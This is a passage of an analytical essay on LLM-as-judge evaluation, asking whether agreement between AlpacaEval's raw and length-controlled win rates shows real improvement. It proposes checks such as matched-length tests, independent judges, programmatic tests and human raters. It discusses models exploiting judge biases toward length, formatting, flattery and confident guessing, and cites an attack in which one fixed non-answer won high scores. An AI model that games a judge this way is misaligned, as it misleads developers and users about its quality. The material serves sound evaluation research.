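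The length correction misleads in a different way when the judge penalizes padding. Suppose φ is −0.3 and a padded response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If the judge gives the padded response a 50 percent chance of winning, the regression predicts 55.7 percent at equal lengths. The correction removes the penalty for padding, even though a user would still have to read it.

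### Inspecting a fit

Papers that use the length-controlled win rate often rely on its agreement with Chatbot Arena. *RainbowPO* (2024), for example, cites the correlation of 0.98. That figure measures agreement on the ranking of many models, which can be high even when the fit for one model is badly wrong. Checking one model's fit requires no new calls to the judge, because the output files already contain the necessary lengths and verdicts.

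A histogram of the length differences shows whether there is overlap. If only 40 of 805 responses are shorter than the baseline's, the prediction at equal length depends heavily on those 40 and on the assumed shape of the tanh curve. Papers usually publish average lengths, but these don't show how much overlap there is.

Developers should also report φ for the model before and after training, with an interval from refitting the regression on resampled prompts. A large change in φ under the same judge suggests that the relation between the length of the model's answers and their content has changed, and that the two controlled rates rest on different corrections. The interval alone can make φ look better determined than it is, because the regression's penalty may hold φ near zero when the data contain little information about it. Developers can check for this by refitting with a weaker penalty.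 If the controlled rate then moves by ten points, it depended on the penalty, and the judge's verdicts were not enough to determine it.

The third check compares the regression's equal-length predictions with the judge's actual preferences on prompts where the two responses are similar in length. Suppose the model's response is within 10 percent of the baseline's length on 120 prompts, and the judge prefers it 41 percent of the time. For the same prompts, the regression's equal-length predictions average 49 percent. With so few prompts, the standard error can be as large as 4.6 points, so the 8-point difference suggests a bad fit but doesn't prove one.

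Agreement between the matched and regression estimates doesn't rule out confounding with content. In the example of the model that answers well on only half of the topics, the prompts with equal lengths are the ones it answers badly, so the matched estimate would be 40 percent, as wrong as the regression's. Detecting this error requires baseline responses of several lengths for every prompt, as in AdapAlpaca, so that the model's long responses on its good topics are also compared with baseline responses of the same length.

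## Why agreement between the two rates is weak evidence

Even if the length correction works perfectly, a rise in both win rates is weak evidence that responses have improved. The usual argument has three premises.

1. The raw win rate rose after training.
2. The length-controlled win rate rose as well.
3. The length-controlled rate removes the judge's bias.
4. Therefore the responses improved.

The first two premises are measurements, so the conclusion depends on the third, which some papers state more strongly than others. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) says that length control "alleviates reward hacking and prevents flawed judgment" (reward hacking is another name for exploitation). *SP2DPO* describes the regression as separating the effects of quality from those of length, as if everything other than length were quality. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference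 Alignment* (2026) claims only that the correction reduces the effect of verbosity.

The regression behind the length-controlled win rate attributes everything except length and prompt difficulty to the model. An older copy of the AlpacaEval leaderboard warned of two biases, toward longer outputs and toward models fine-tuned on the judge's own outputs. Length control addresses the first. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) repeats the second warning for the length-controlled rate and adds that its own comparison models had mostly learned from GPT-4's outputs.

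### Two numbers from one set of verdicts

Two measurements support each other when they can go wrong separately. The length-controlled win rate is calculated from the same prompts, responses and verdicts as the raw rate, plus the response lengths, so an error in the shared data can affect both. Similarly, if someone weighs themselves in shoes and then subtracts the shoes' estimated weight, a scale that reads three kilos too heavy makes both numbers three kilos too high.

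Suppose a new version of a model gives wrong medical doses on 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the judge doesn't detect the errors. It gives each of these responses a 0.8 probability of winning, when a careful reader would have given 0.2. The raw win rate is then too high by 40 × 0.6 / 805, or 3.0 points. If the errors are unrelated to length, the length-controlled rate is too high by about the same amount.

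Chance also tends to move the two rates together, because both are computed from the same verdicts. If a developer reruns an unchanged model with fresh random sampling, the raw rate will rise about half the time. If the controlled rate came from a separate experiment, both would rise in only a quarter of such reruns. With the same verdicts, both rise in closer to half. Chance can't explain a 20-point rise, but it can produce a one-point rise in both rates almost as easily as in one.

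Other statistics computed from the same verdicts have the same limitation. *Rewarding Better Thinking* reports a third AlpacaEval figure, the discrete win rate, which counts each comparison as a win or a loss and ignores how confident the judge was. For three other sets of prompts, it also reports a confidence interval around the gain in win rate, computed by resampling the comparisons 10,000 times. The interval shows how much the gain depends on which prompts were in the sets, but not whether the judge is biased on all of them.

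### When the two rates agree by default

The two rates also agree when the model's responses are about as long as the baseline's or when the length sensitivity φ is near zero, because the correction then has little to remove.

In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (September 2026), Chay-intr, Harnchang and colleagues trained small Thai–English translation models called ChindaMT. For each comparison with a rival system, a judge chose between the two systems' translations of 400 texts, and the researchers fitted AlpacaEval's regression to the verdicts to get a length-controlled win rate. They describe this rate as agreeing with the raw rate within 1 to 2 points, but in their printed results the difference is more than 2 points in 20 of the 56 comparisons and reaches 5.8 in one.

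The task probably explains most of this agreement. Two translations of the same sentence tend to be about equally long, so neither system's output is consistently longer and the length terms largely cancel. The judge's instructions also call for a significant penalty on any text beyond the translation, so it is less likely to reward extra words. Both reasons hold whether or not the judge assesses accuracy correctly. If it favored formal Thai and Thai readers didn't, a system that wrote formally would gain on both rates.

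On plain translation, the 4-billion-parameter ChindaMT had a raw win rate of 62.1 percent and a length-controlled win rate of 61.8 percent against a rival of the same size. With judges from two other model families, the raw win rate was only 55.0 and 54.1 percent. Comparing the first two rates would not have shown that the result depended on the judge.

The controlled rate can also introduce errors. In one comparison, Chay-intr and colleagues got controlled rates of 82.7 and 80.7 percent when they fitted the regression separately to each direction of translation, but 78.6 percent when they fitted it to both together. A raw win rate over all the texts has to lie between the rates for the two directions, while a regression estimate can fall outside that range. Even a small difference between raw and controlled rates therefore doesn't confirm that the regression fits well.

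φ can be near zero because the judge has little interest in length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measured how much more often judges favored the longer response than people did. The excess was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored length about 2 points less than people did. These figures are relative to human choices, so they aren't estimates of φ, but they suggest that φ varies widely between judges.

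A judge with low length bias isn't necessarily a good judge. When *PRIMEAPE* left out three judges of low validity, the average bias rose from 4.7 to 6.5 points, so those three had favored longer answers less than the others did. With judges like these, the raw and length-controlled win rates may agree closely because the verdicts don't follow anything very consistently, including length.

### Three explanations in numbers

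A developer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the agreement should change her mind. The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing the results, she considers three explanations for any gain: the responses are better, the model exploits the judge's bias toward length, or it exploits some other bias of the judge. She gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

She then estimates how likely both rates are to rise under each explanation. A real gain would usually raise both, so she puts the chance at 0.9. Exploiting length would raise the raw rate but seldom the controlled one, so she puts the chance of both rising at 0.1 to allow for a bad fit. Exploiting headings or flattery would raise both as reliably as a real gain, so she puts that chance at 0.9 too.

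| Explanation | Before | Chance that both rates rise | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
| Length exploitation | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Other exploitation | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.700, gives the last column. The probability of a real gain rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and that of other exploitation rises from 0.25 to 0.32, because length has become a less probable explanation. The odds of a real gain against other exploitation remain 2 to 1, since the results were equally likely under both explanations.

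If a developer trusts her judge more and starts from 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, the probability of a real gain rises to 0.88. Most of that confidence comes from her starting probabilities, which she must justify in some other way, such as with an earlier comparison of the judge with human raters. If she keeps the original probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 but doubts the regression and raises the chance for length exploitation from 0.1 to 0.4, the probability of a real gain is only 0.58.

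A test can change the odds between real improvement and exploiting the judge in some way other than length only if its result is likely to differ between the two. If a model that really improved would pass 80 percent of the time, and one that exploited the judge would pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass would raise the odds of real improvement from 2:1 to 8:1.

In practice, a rise in win rate can be partly improvement and partly exploitation of the judge, although the example treats the two as exclusive. Agreement between the rates doesn't show which explanation is right or, if both are, how much each contributed.

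### Headings, bold text and lists

How much weight to give "other exploitation" depends on whether judges really respond to features besides length. Formatting is the easiest of these to measure. Style control adds it to the regression, and Li, Chiang and colleagues built a version of this adjustment into Arena-Hard. For responses A and B, the regression predicts that the judge prefers A with probability

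q = logistic( (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Each β is the strength of a model with style taken out. The four z values compare the responses on length in tokens and on the density of headings, bold text and lists. Each starts as a relative difference,

z = (feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

which the regression then rescales. The γ coefficients measure how strongly the judge's preference follows each feature. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, they are the same for all models.

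The researchers tested the adjustment by giving three models different instructions about style and scoring each version. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. Markdown is markup for headings, bold text and lists.

| Instruction | Average tokens | Bold elements per 100 tokens | Unadjusted score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 0.73 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 0.96 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
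| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 1.78 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 0.12 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 0.68 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Forbidding markdown lowered the model's score by 7.0 points before style control and 1.8 after it. The responses were also 14 percent shorter, so formatting may not account for the whole loss, but the regression attributes most of it to the four features together. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same instruction lowered the score by 16.9 points before style control and 13.0 after it, so the four features don't explain most of that loss. Either the ban on markdown made the responses worse in substance, or the judge was reacting to something the regression doesn't measure.

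The row for maximum markdown is evidence that judges don't reward every extra heading. Those responses were as long as the ordinary ones and much more heavily formatted, yet the judge scored them about the same. Style control then took 10 points off for markup that hadn't raised the score, probably because the shared coefficients reflect what formatting is usually worth across all models. Li, Chiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the style-controlled scores through length or markdown. The experiment supports this for the instructions they tried, since the uninstructed version scored highest for all three models, but it also suggests that the adjustment can penalise a model unfairly. They found length the most influential of the four features, with formatting secondary.

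They also checked how closely models' benchmark scores correlate with their average response length. Pearson correlation measures how well the numbers fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the two rankings match.

| | Pearson correlation with length | Spearman correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted score | 0.364 | 0.125 |
| Style-controlled score | 0.193 | −0.025 |

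Style control lowers both, as it should. But even the unadjusted ranking of models barely correlated with length, although asking Llama for more detail raised its score by 9 points. Models differ in so many ways that a bias large enough to decide a comparison between two versions of one model may barely show up in a correlation across many models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bias toward headings or length just because the leaderboard as a whole doesn't correlate with either.

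Style control also adjusts only for features that someone chose to measure. It has no term for a confident tone or for flattery, which judges preferred far more often than people did in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

### Informative and wrong

A response can also win because it seems to offer more information. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, said that the image didn't show the name.

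The researchers define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, through explanations, facts, context or examples. They had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without showing it the image, and told it to ignore correctness. They then split the pairs into those where human annotators had preferred the more informative answer and those where they had preferred the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. GPT-4o as judge agreed with people on 85.3 percent of the first group and 26.3 percent of the second, a bias of 59.0 points.

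More informative answers tend to be longer, so this bias could have been a preference for length. Zou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on pairs of nearly equal length. The table shows the bias in points on two benchmarks, before and after that restriction.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
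| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Between 61 and 83 percent of the bias remained at equal lengths. If judges of ordinary text behave the same way, training a model to replace "I'm not sure" with a specific guess would raise both its raw and length-controlled win rates, because the guess needn't be longer than the admission.

These results may not carry over to judges of text, because all of the judges tested compared answers about images and hardly used the images. Taking the image away from GPT-4o lowered its accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge only from 66.5 to 65.5 percent. A text judge can read everything it needs except the facts, which it may already know. Some of the measured bias may also reflect difficulty, since a judge has to notice an error to see why people preferred the less informative answer. The park example counts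 against that explanation, because the model could evidently read the image, but it is only one example. For AlpacaEval, the experiment shows that a strong bias toward detail can persist when answers are equal in length, but not how strong that bias is in a text judge.

### Judges and their students

The second bias in AlpacaEval's old warning, toward models trained on the judge's outputs, is now called preference leakage. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, use the term for a score that is too high because the model that produced the training data is related to the judge. The two may be the same model, one may be derived from the other, or they may belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT. The trained model, or student, picks up its teacher's wording, format and style, which the judge favors because they resemble its own.

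To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. They compared the students in pairs, with each of the two teachers as judge. A student's excess is how far its win rate from its own teacher lies above the average of its win rates from both teachers, as a share of that average:

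excess = (own − average) / average

The leakage score for a pair is the mean of the two students' excesses. If each student wins 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other teacher, its average is 50 percent and its excess is 10 / 50, or 20 percent, so the leakage score is also 20 percent.

| Student model | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
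|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Llama and Gemini | 25.4% | 18.4% |

If the two students are evenly matched, the AlpacaEval 2 scores of around 18 percent mean that each student wins about 59 percent of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 41 percent when the other teacher is. That difference is larger than most gains from preference optimisation.

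Every large score involves Gemini, however, and the scores for GPT-4o and Llama are close to zero. The leakage score measures how differently two judges treat the same pair of students. If GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences, each may favor both students because of them, and the score won't detect it, so a low score doesn't show that a judge is unbiased. A high score doesn't prove that a judge is wrong either, since two judges can disagree because one of them rewards something that users also value. The experiment is better evidence that a student's score depends on its teacher than of how far the score exceeds the student's value to users.

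The effect grew as the related model's text made up more of the training data, and it was strongest in the smallest student models. Li, Sun and colleagues suspect that small models mainly learn the features that recur in every example, such as format. Most of the models in AlpacaEval papers are small.

In this experiment, the teacher wrote the responses that the student imitated. In preference optimisation, a model related to the judge often chooses the better of two responses instead. That could pass on the judge's preferences even more directly, because the choices are the training signal, but the experiment didn't test this. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge, the closest possible relation. The ChindaMT models are a milder case. A Qwen3.5 model rewrote their training translations, and a Qwen3.6 model from the same family judged the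 results. Chay-intr and colleagues acknowledge this connection and address it with the two outside judges.

Being related to the judge doesn't always affect a model's ranking much. When Li, Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's rankings on Arena-Hard with human rankings, GPT-4 Turbo placed five OpenAI models an average of 0.6 places higher than humans did and four Claude models an average of 0.8 places lower. But those models were quite different from each other. Two versions of one model are closer in quality, so a small bias matters more. Length control helps remove that bias only if the model related to the judge happens to write longer answers.

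In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that the same text, submitted for every instruction and answering none of them, could score 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate and 76.9 percent on its raw win rate. This was a deliberate attack, so it does not show how often ordinary training exploits a judge.

### What agreement does establish

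When both rates rise by much more than their standard errors, luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the model's response lengths also overlap with the baseline's and the regression fits, length alone is unlikely to explain the rise either. The developer can then say that this judge, on these prompts, prefers the new responses for some reason besides their length.

Agreement between the rates is still informative because they can disagree. Ayyagari tested several claims that one model beats another on AlpacaEval, using the raw rate and two versions of the length-controlled rate. Three claims held on all three rates with all three judges, including Qwen3-Next-80B's win over its larger relative. Another ordering came to depend on the choice of judge and correction once length was controlled.

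A rise in the length-controlled win rate is more informative when response length could plausibly explain the rise in the raw rate. It could for the base Mistral-7B, whose responses doubled in length under SimPO training, so the rise in its controlled rate is informative. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses became slightly shorter, so a judge that favors longer responses was already unlikely to have raised its raw rate because of length, and the rise in its controlled rate adds little evidence.

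## Checks that add new evidence

When both win rates have risen, a developer needs further checks to find out why. These range from a few minutes of computing to weeks of paid human work. It makes sense to start with the quickest, because if the gain disappears there, the slower checks are unnecessary.

### Noise from the prompts and the judge

A win rate measured on 805 prompts would come out somewhat differently on another 805 prompts of the same kind. If every verdict is a plain win or loss and the model wins a share p of them, the standard error in points is

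standard error = 100 × √( p × (1 − p) / 805 )

At a win rate of 40 percent, the formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points. AlpacaEval's judge gives probabilities, which usually vary a little less than plain wins and losses. Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.2 points for the base-setting Mistral model trained with SimPO, which had a raw win rate of 20.8 percent. The formula gives 1.4 points for that win rate.

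For a training method, the error of the gain matters more. Two versions of a model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, and this shared variation cancels in the difference between them. If both win rates are near p, and r is the correlation between the two versions' scores across prompts, then

standard error of the gain = 100 × √( 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r) / 805 )

At a win rate of 40 percent, the standard error of the gain is 2.4 points if r is 0, 1.7 if r is 0.5 and 1.1 if r is 0.8. A gain generally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. He, Zhou and colleagues reported a 1.07-point gain for a small Gemma model. If the length-controlled rate is as noisy as the raw one, that gain would be only about one standard error even with an r of 0.8.

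A paired bootstrap avoids having to guess r or assume how noisy the controlled rate is.

1. Draw 805 prompts at random from the original 805, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take both versions' verdicts and response lengths for the drawn prompts.
3. Refit each version's length regression to these data, keeping the stored difficulty values, and compute both raw and both controlled rates.
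4. Record the gain in each rate.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the recorded gains is the interval.

Refitting matters because the length sensitivity φ is an estimate. A bootstrap that keeps φ fixed treats the length correction as exact and gives an interval that is too narrow. The procedure needs no new verdicts. It can show that a gain is too large to be luck in the choice of prompts, but it can't detect a bias that affects all the prompts. It also leaves out luck in training, since a second run with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model.

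Judges add noise of their own. Ayyagari kept the responses of ten models fixed and had each judge repeat all of its verdicts ten times. He set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable token and should in theory give the same verdict every time. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro still changed its verdict at least once on 13.5 percent of comparisons, and two repeats of the same comparison disagreed 5.3 percent of the time.

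He then used a paired bootstrap to test whether each model on the resulting leaderboards was really ahead of the next one down. Ten models make nine neighbouring pairs. In the table, a pair is unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of 20,000 resamples.

| Benchmark | Judge | Repeats that disagree | Unresolved pairs | Unresolved if the judge were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
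| AlpacaEval 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.29% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24% | 2 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.71% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Arena-Hard | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

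Most of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. When each verdict is a plain win or loss, a 5.29 percent disagreement rate corresponds to a variance of about 0.026 per verdict, out of a total of 0.24 at a 40 percent win rate. A perfectly consistent judge would lower the standard error only from 1.73 to 1.63 percentage points. The judge's share of the variance is larger in a paired comparison, because shared prompt difficulty cancels out but the judge's random errors don't.

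Repeats still matter for very close pairs. Gemini reversed the order of Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B in four of its ten repeats. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats for any published score and considers Arena-Hard gaps below 3 points unsupported. That threshold depends on the benchmark's 500 prompts and the ten models he tested. His disagreement rates may be too low, because he didn't prevent the cloud platform from returning stored verdicts. A low disagreement rate also doesn't show that a judge is accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts almost never changed, but a judge that always picked the answer with bold headings would be just as consistent.

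### Responses written to the same length

If the gain is larger than chance would explain, the next step is to test the effect of length directly. A developer can have both versions of the model write responses of equal length and have the judge compare them, rather than rely on the regression's prediction.

For each prompt, the developer asks both versions for a response with the same number of words as the old version's ordinary response, and accepts those within, say, 10 percent of that number. She then repeats the test using the length of the new version's ordinary response. The judge compares the old and new responses directly, seeing each pair in both orders. Three invented sets of results show how to interpret the test. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the new version wins.

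| | Ordinary responses | Both at the old length | Both at the new length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length explains the gain | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Length explains none of it | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The new version needs the space | 60 | 51 | 59 |

In the last row, the new version is better only when both versions write long responses. A judge's preference for length can't explain that result, because the old version's responses are just as long. The new version may be using the extra length better, for example by covering more cases while the old version repeats itself. Testing only at the old length would not have shown this difference.

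The test requires 3,220 new responses and as many verdicts. At the price of AlpacaEval's early GPT-4 judge, the verdicts would cost about $45. Unlike the regression, the test doesn't require the effect of length to follow a particular curve, or the model's longer and shorter responses to different prompts to be otherwise comparable.

The main difficulty is getting the lengths right, since even strong models often miss a requested length. If a developer drops the prompts on which one version misses the target, the remaining prompts may favor whichever version is easier to steer. Cutting responses off at the target length instead leaves them unfinished. Ayyagari capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13 percent of the Arena-Hard answers by his count, and he warns that judges may have treated the incomplete answers differently.

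As in the experiment with lawyers, asking for a specific length also changes the content, so the result applies to responses users wouldn't ordinarily receive. If the new version has learned a layout or tone that the judge scores higher, it will use that style at any length.

### A judge with no part in the training

Scoring the existing responses with a second judge can reveal a gain that depends on the first judge's preferences, because the second may not share them. This costs about as much as the original evaluation. The second judge should also be unrelated to whatever supplied the training signal, such as the reward model or the model that chose the preferred responses.

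In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same large Qwen3 model to label training data and to judge the result. They used the labels to train models to compare two chains of reasoning about the same maths problem. To test whether this training had improved a model's own reasoning, they had Qwen3 compare that reasoning with a conventionally trained model's. The new model won 140 comparisons and lost 107, excluding ties and cases without a clear majority. The judge favored the chain presented second by 22 points, and after the researchers corrected for this, the new model's win rate was 55.9 percent.

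They had compared only chains with the same status, both correct or both wrong, so the preference couldn't come from the final answers alone. But the judge had also taught the model what good reasoning looks like. Its verdicts may show that the reasoning got better, or only that the model learned its teacher's preferences. (Li, Zhou and colleagues checked the judge against people, and they also report better scores on maths problems with known answers, which are more independent evidence.)

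Qwen3-Next-80B's win over the larger Qwen3-235B avoids this problem because no judge came from the Qwen family. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all ranked the smaller model higher in every one of their ten repeats, although Ayyagari had expected the larger one to win simply because of its size. The win held on the raw rate and on both of his length-controlled rates. One of these used only the prompts on which a model's response was within 25 percent of the baseline's length, and the other came from a logistic regression similar to AlpacaEval's.

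This rules out one judge's unusual preferences and inconsistent verdicts as explanations. Length is an unlikely explanation too, because the two corrections have different weaknesses: the matched prompts leave out part of the benchmark, and the regression depends on an assumed shape for the length effect. However, all three judges compared the same responses to the same 805 prompts, always with the baseline's response first, so they could still share a bias toward the smaller model's style. The repeats also don't show how the two models would compare on new prompts, and no people rated the responses. The ranking looks surprising only because we would guess from size that the larger model is better, so the surprise isn't evidence that the judges were wrong.

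Another pair of models in the same study shows that judges can share a bias. All three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5 on the raw rate in every repeat. Qwen's responses were longer, averaging 2,577 characters to Claude's 1,471. After length control, the order depended on the judge and the method. A developer who looked only at the raw rates would have seen all three judges agree on a result that may have come from length.

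Disagreement between judges is often more informative than agreement. Ayyagari tested 15 model orderings that he expected from model generations, vendors' product tiers, public leaderboards or his own guesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 12 of them in all ten repeats, but only eight held with every judge that tested them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. Gemini may have favored its own responses, but the answers cut off by the token cap could also explain the difference.

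The more a second judge's preferences resemble the first's, the less evidence it adds. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, the odds of a real gain against exploitation of something other than length were 2 to 1 after both win rates had risen. Suppose a real gain would also produce a favourable verdict from the second judge 90 percent of the time. If exploitation would produce one only 30 percent of the time, a favourable verdict raises the odds to 6 to 1. If the judges are so alike that exploitation would produce one 80 percent of the time, the odds rise only to 2.25 to 1. For a preference that many judges share, such as one for flattery, 80 percent may be closer to the truth.

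### Tests that a program can mark

Some instructions are precise enough for a program to check, such as a request for exactly four paragraphs or for a response without commas. IFEval consists of such instructions, and it tracked human votes better than either win rate in the comparison by Liu, Liu and Cohan. IFBench is a newer and harder benchmark of the same kind. Under its strict scoring, a response is correct only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt. These tests take little work beyond generating the responses, and flattery or a confident tone can't raise the score.

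*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, from September 2026, reports a clear disagreement between such a test and a judge. The researchers trained two models by reinforcement learning on 13,000 open-ended prompts, using a reward model that scored response quality. They then tested the models on IFBench and the two parts of Arena-Hard version 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Model | IFBench | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
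|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, before training | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, after training | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 |

GLM's scores with the judge rose by more than 30 points on both parts of Arena-Hard, while its IFBench score fell by nearly 13 points. Qwen's IFBench loss was small, but all three of its training runs ended below the starting model. Qwen's length-controlled scores also rose on both parts of Arena-Hard, from 15.0 to 16.6 on hard prompts and from 18.9 to 46.2 on creative writing. Someone who looked only at raw and length-controlled win rates would have concluded that Qwen had improved and missed that it followed precise instructions less reliably.

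The fall in the IFBench score doesn't prove that the rise in the creative-writing score came from exploitation, because a model can get better at telling stories and worse at counting paragraphs. But a user who asks for four paragraphs and gets six has received a worse response, so the test does show that the model didn't improve on every kind of instruction. The choice of reward seems to matter. When the researchers instead used a Qwen3.5 model to score the training responses, either with a list of criteria or with one overall score, IFBench rose to about 33, but the creative-writing scores reached only 28.9 and 23.5, compared with 48.2 with the reward model. Developers who compare these rewards by win rate alone would choose the one that lowered IFBench.

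The SimPO models had a similar problem with school maths. After SimPO training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems with known numerical answers, fell from 68.7 to 50.7 percent, although its raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates rose by 15 and 19 points. All four Mistral and Llama models that Meng and colleagues trained with SimPO lost accuracy on GSM8K. The problem isn't specific to SimPO, because ordinary DPO lowered the same Llama model's accuracy to 49.8 percent. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including the training data and a mismatch in how the test formatted its prompts. If the mismatch contributed, part of the loss may be an artefact of the test. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the SimPO-trained Llama model improved from 51.7 to 60.7.

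These tests are most useful when they target a suspected form of exploitation. A developer who suspects that the judge rewards confident guesses can ask the model questions that have no answer and count how often it declines to give one. Li, Zhou and colleagues did this with AbstentionBench and found that all four models they tested declined fewer of the unanswerable questions after conventional reinforcement learning on maths problems. The drop was 2 to 4 points for three Qwen3 models and 17 points for a small Llama model. A language model scored the responses that simple rules couldn't classify, but it checked them against a known label, which leaves much less room for subjective judgment.

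Developers can also exploit tests of this kind by training directly on checkable instructions, and a test that only counts paragraphs would pass a response with meaningless content. Most requests to a chatbot have no checkable answer. A good result therefore supports a claim of improvement only on the skill the test covers. A bad result can still expose a loss that the judge missed.

### Human raters

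People may not share a bias that all the judges share, so human ratings are the most direct check on it. If people prefer the new responses 57 percent of the time, a study needs about 400 independent comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference. At 30 cents per comparison, the crowd-work rate in AlpacaEval's documentation, the study would cost about $120. Experts cost far more, but crowd workers who spend two minutes on a response may miss an error that the judge also missed, such as a wrong medical dose.

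The developer also needs to control for people's own preference for length, as the experiment with lawyers suggests. The simplest way is to show raters responses that both versions wrote to the same length. Raters can also compare the ordinary responses, since those are what users would receive, and the developer can see how far the two results differ. Asking raters separately whether each response is correct and which one they prefer also helps, as does giving them enough time to look up facts. If the new version wins on preference but makes more errors, the preference result alone would be misleading.

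Chatbot Arena provides human comparisons on a much larger scale. Meng and colleagues submitted their strongest model, Gemma-2-9B-it trained with SimPO. By 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, while the original Gemma ranked 36th, and it was first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Because the voters wrote their own prompts and had no connection with the AlpacaEval judge, their votes make it unlikely that the model had merely learned to produce answers that GPT-4 Turbo prefers on 805 familiar prompts.

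The votes support the conclusion that the model improved, but its change in rank is weak evidence of how much. On the Elo scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. The model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval had risen by 1.14 in log-odds and its controlled rate by 0.92, or about 200 and 160 Elo points. On the controlled estimate, visitors should have preferred the trained model to the original 72 percent of the time. A climb of 11 places could reflect a lead of that size or a much smaller one, depending on how close together the models in between were rated. Telling which requires the Elo ratings of both the original and the trained model.

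AlpacaEval also placed the trained Gemma well above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, with controlled win rates of 72.4 and 55.0 percent. Their responses were almost equally long, at 1,833 and 1,802 characters, so length had little to do with the difference. Converted in the same way, the two rates predict a lead of about 130 Elo points for Gemma, which has only 9 billion parameters. Human voters would have agreed only if GPT-4 Turbo had ranked below 25th on the same day. Gemma's ranking above its own earlier version doesn't test whether it is better than GPT-4 Turbo.

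The trained model's responses were 17 percent longer than the original's on AlpacaEval, and extra length may have won it some votes on the Arena too, so even the direction of the gain is not completely certain. Arena ranks with style control would be more convincing.

### The checks applied to a 2026 paper

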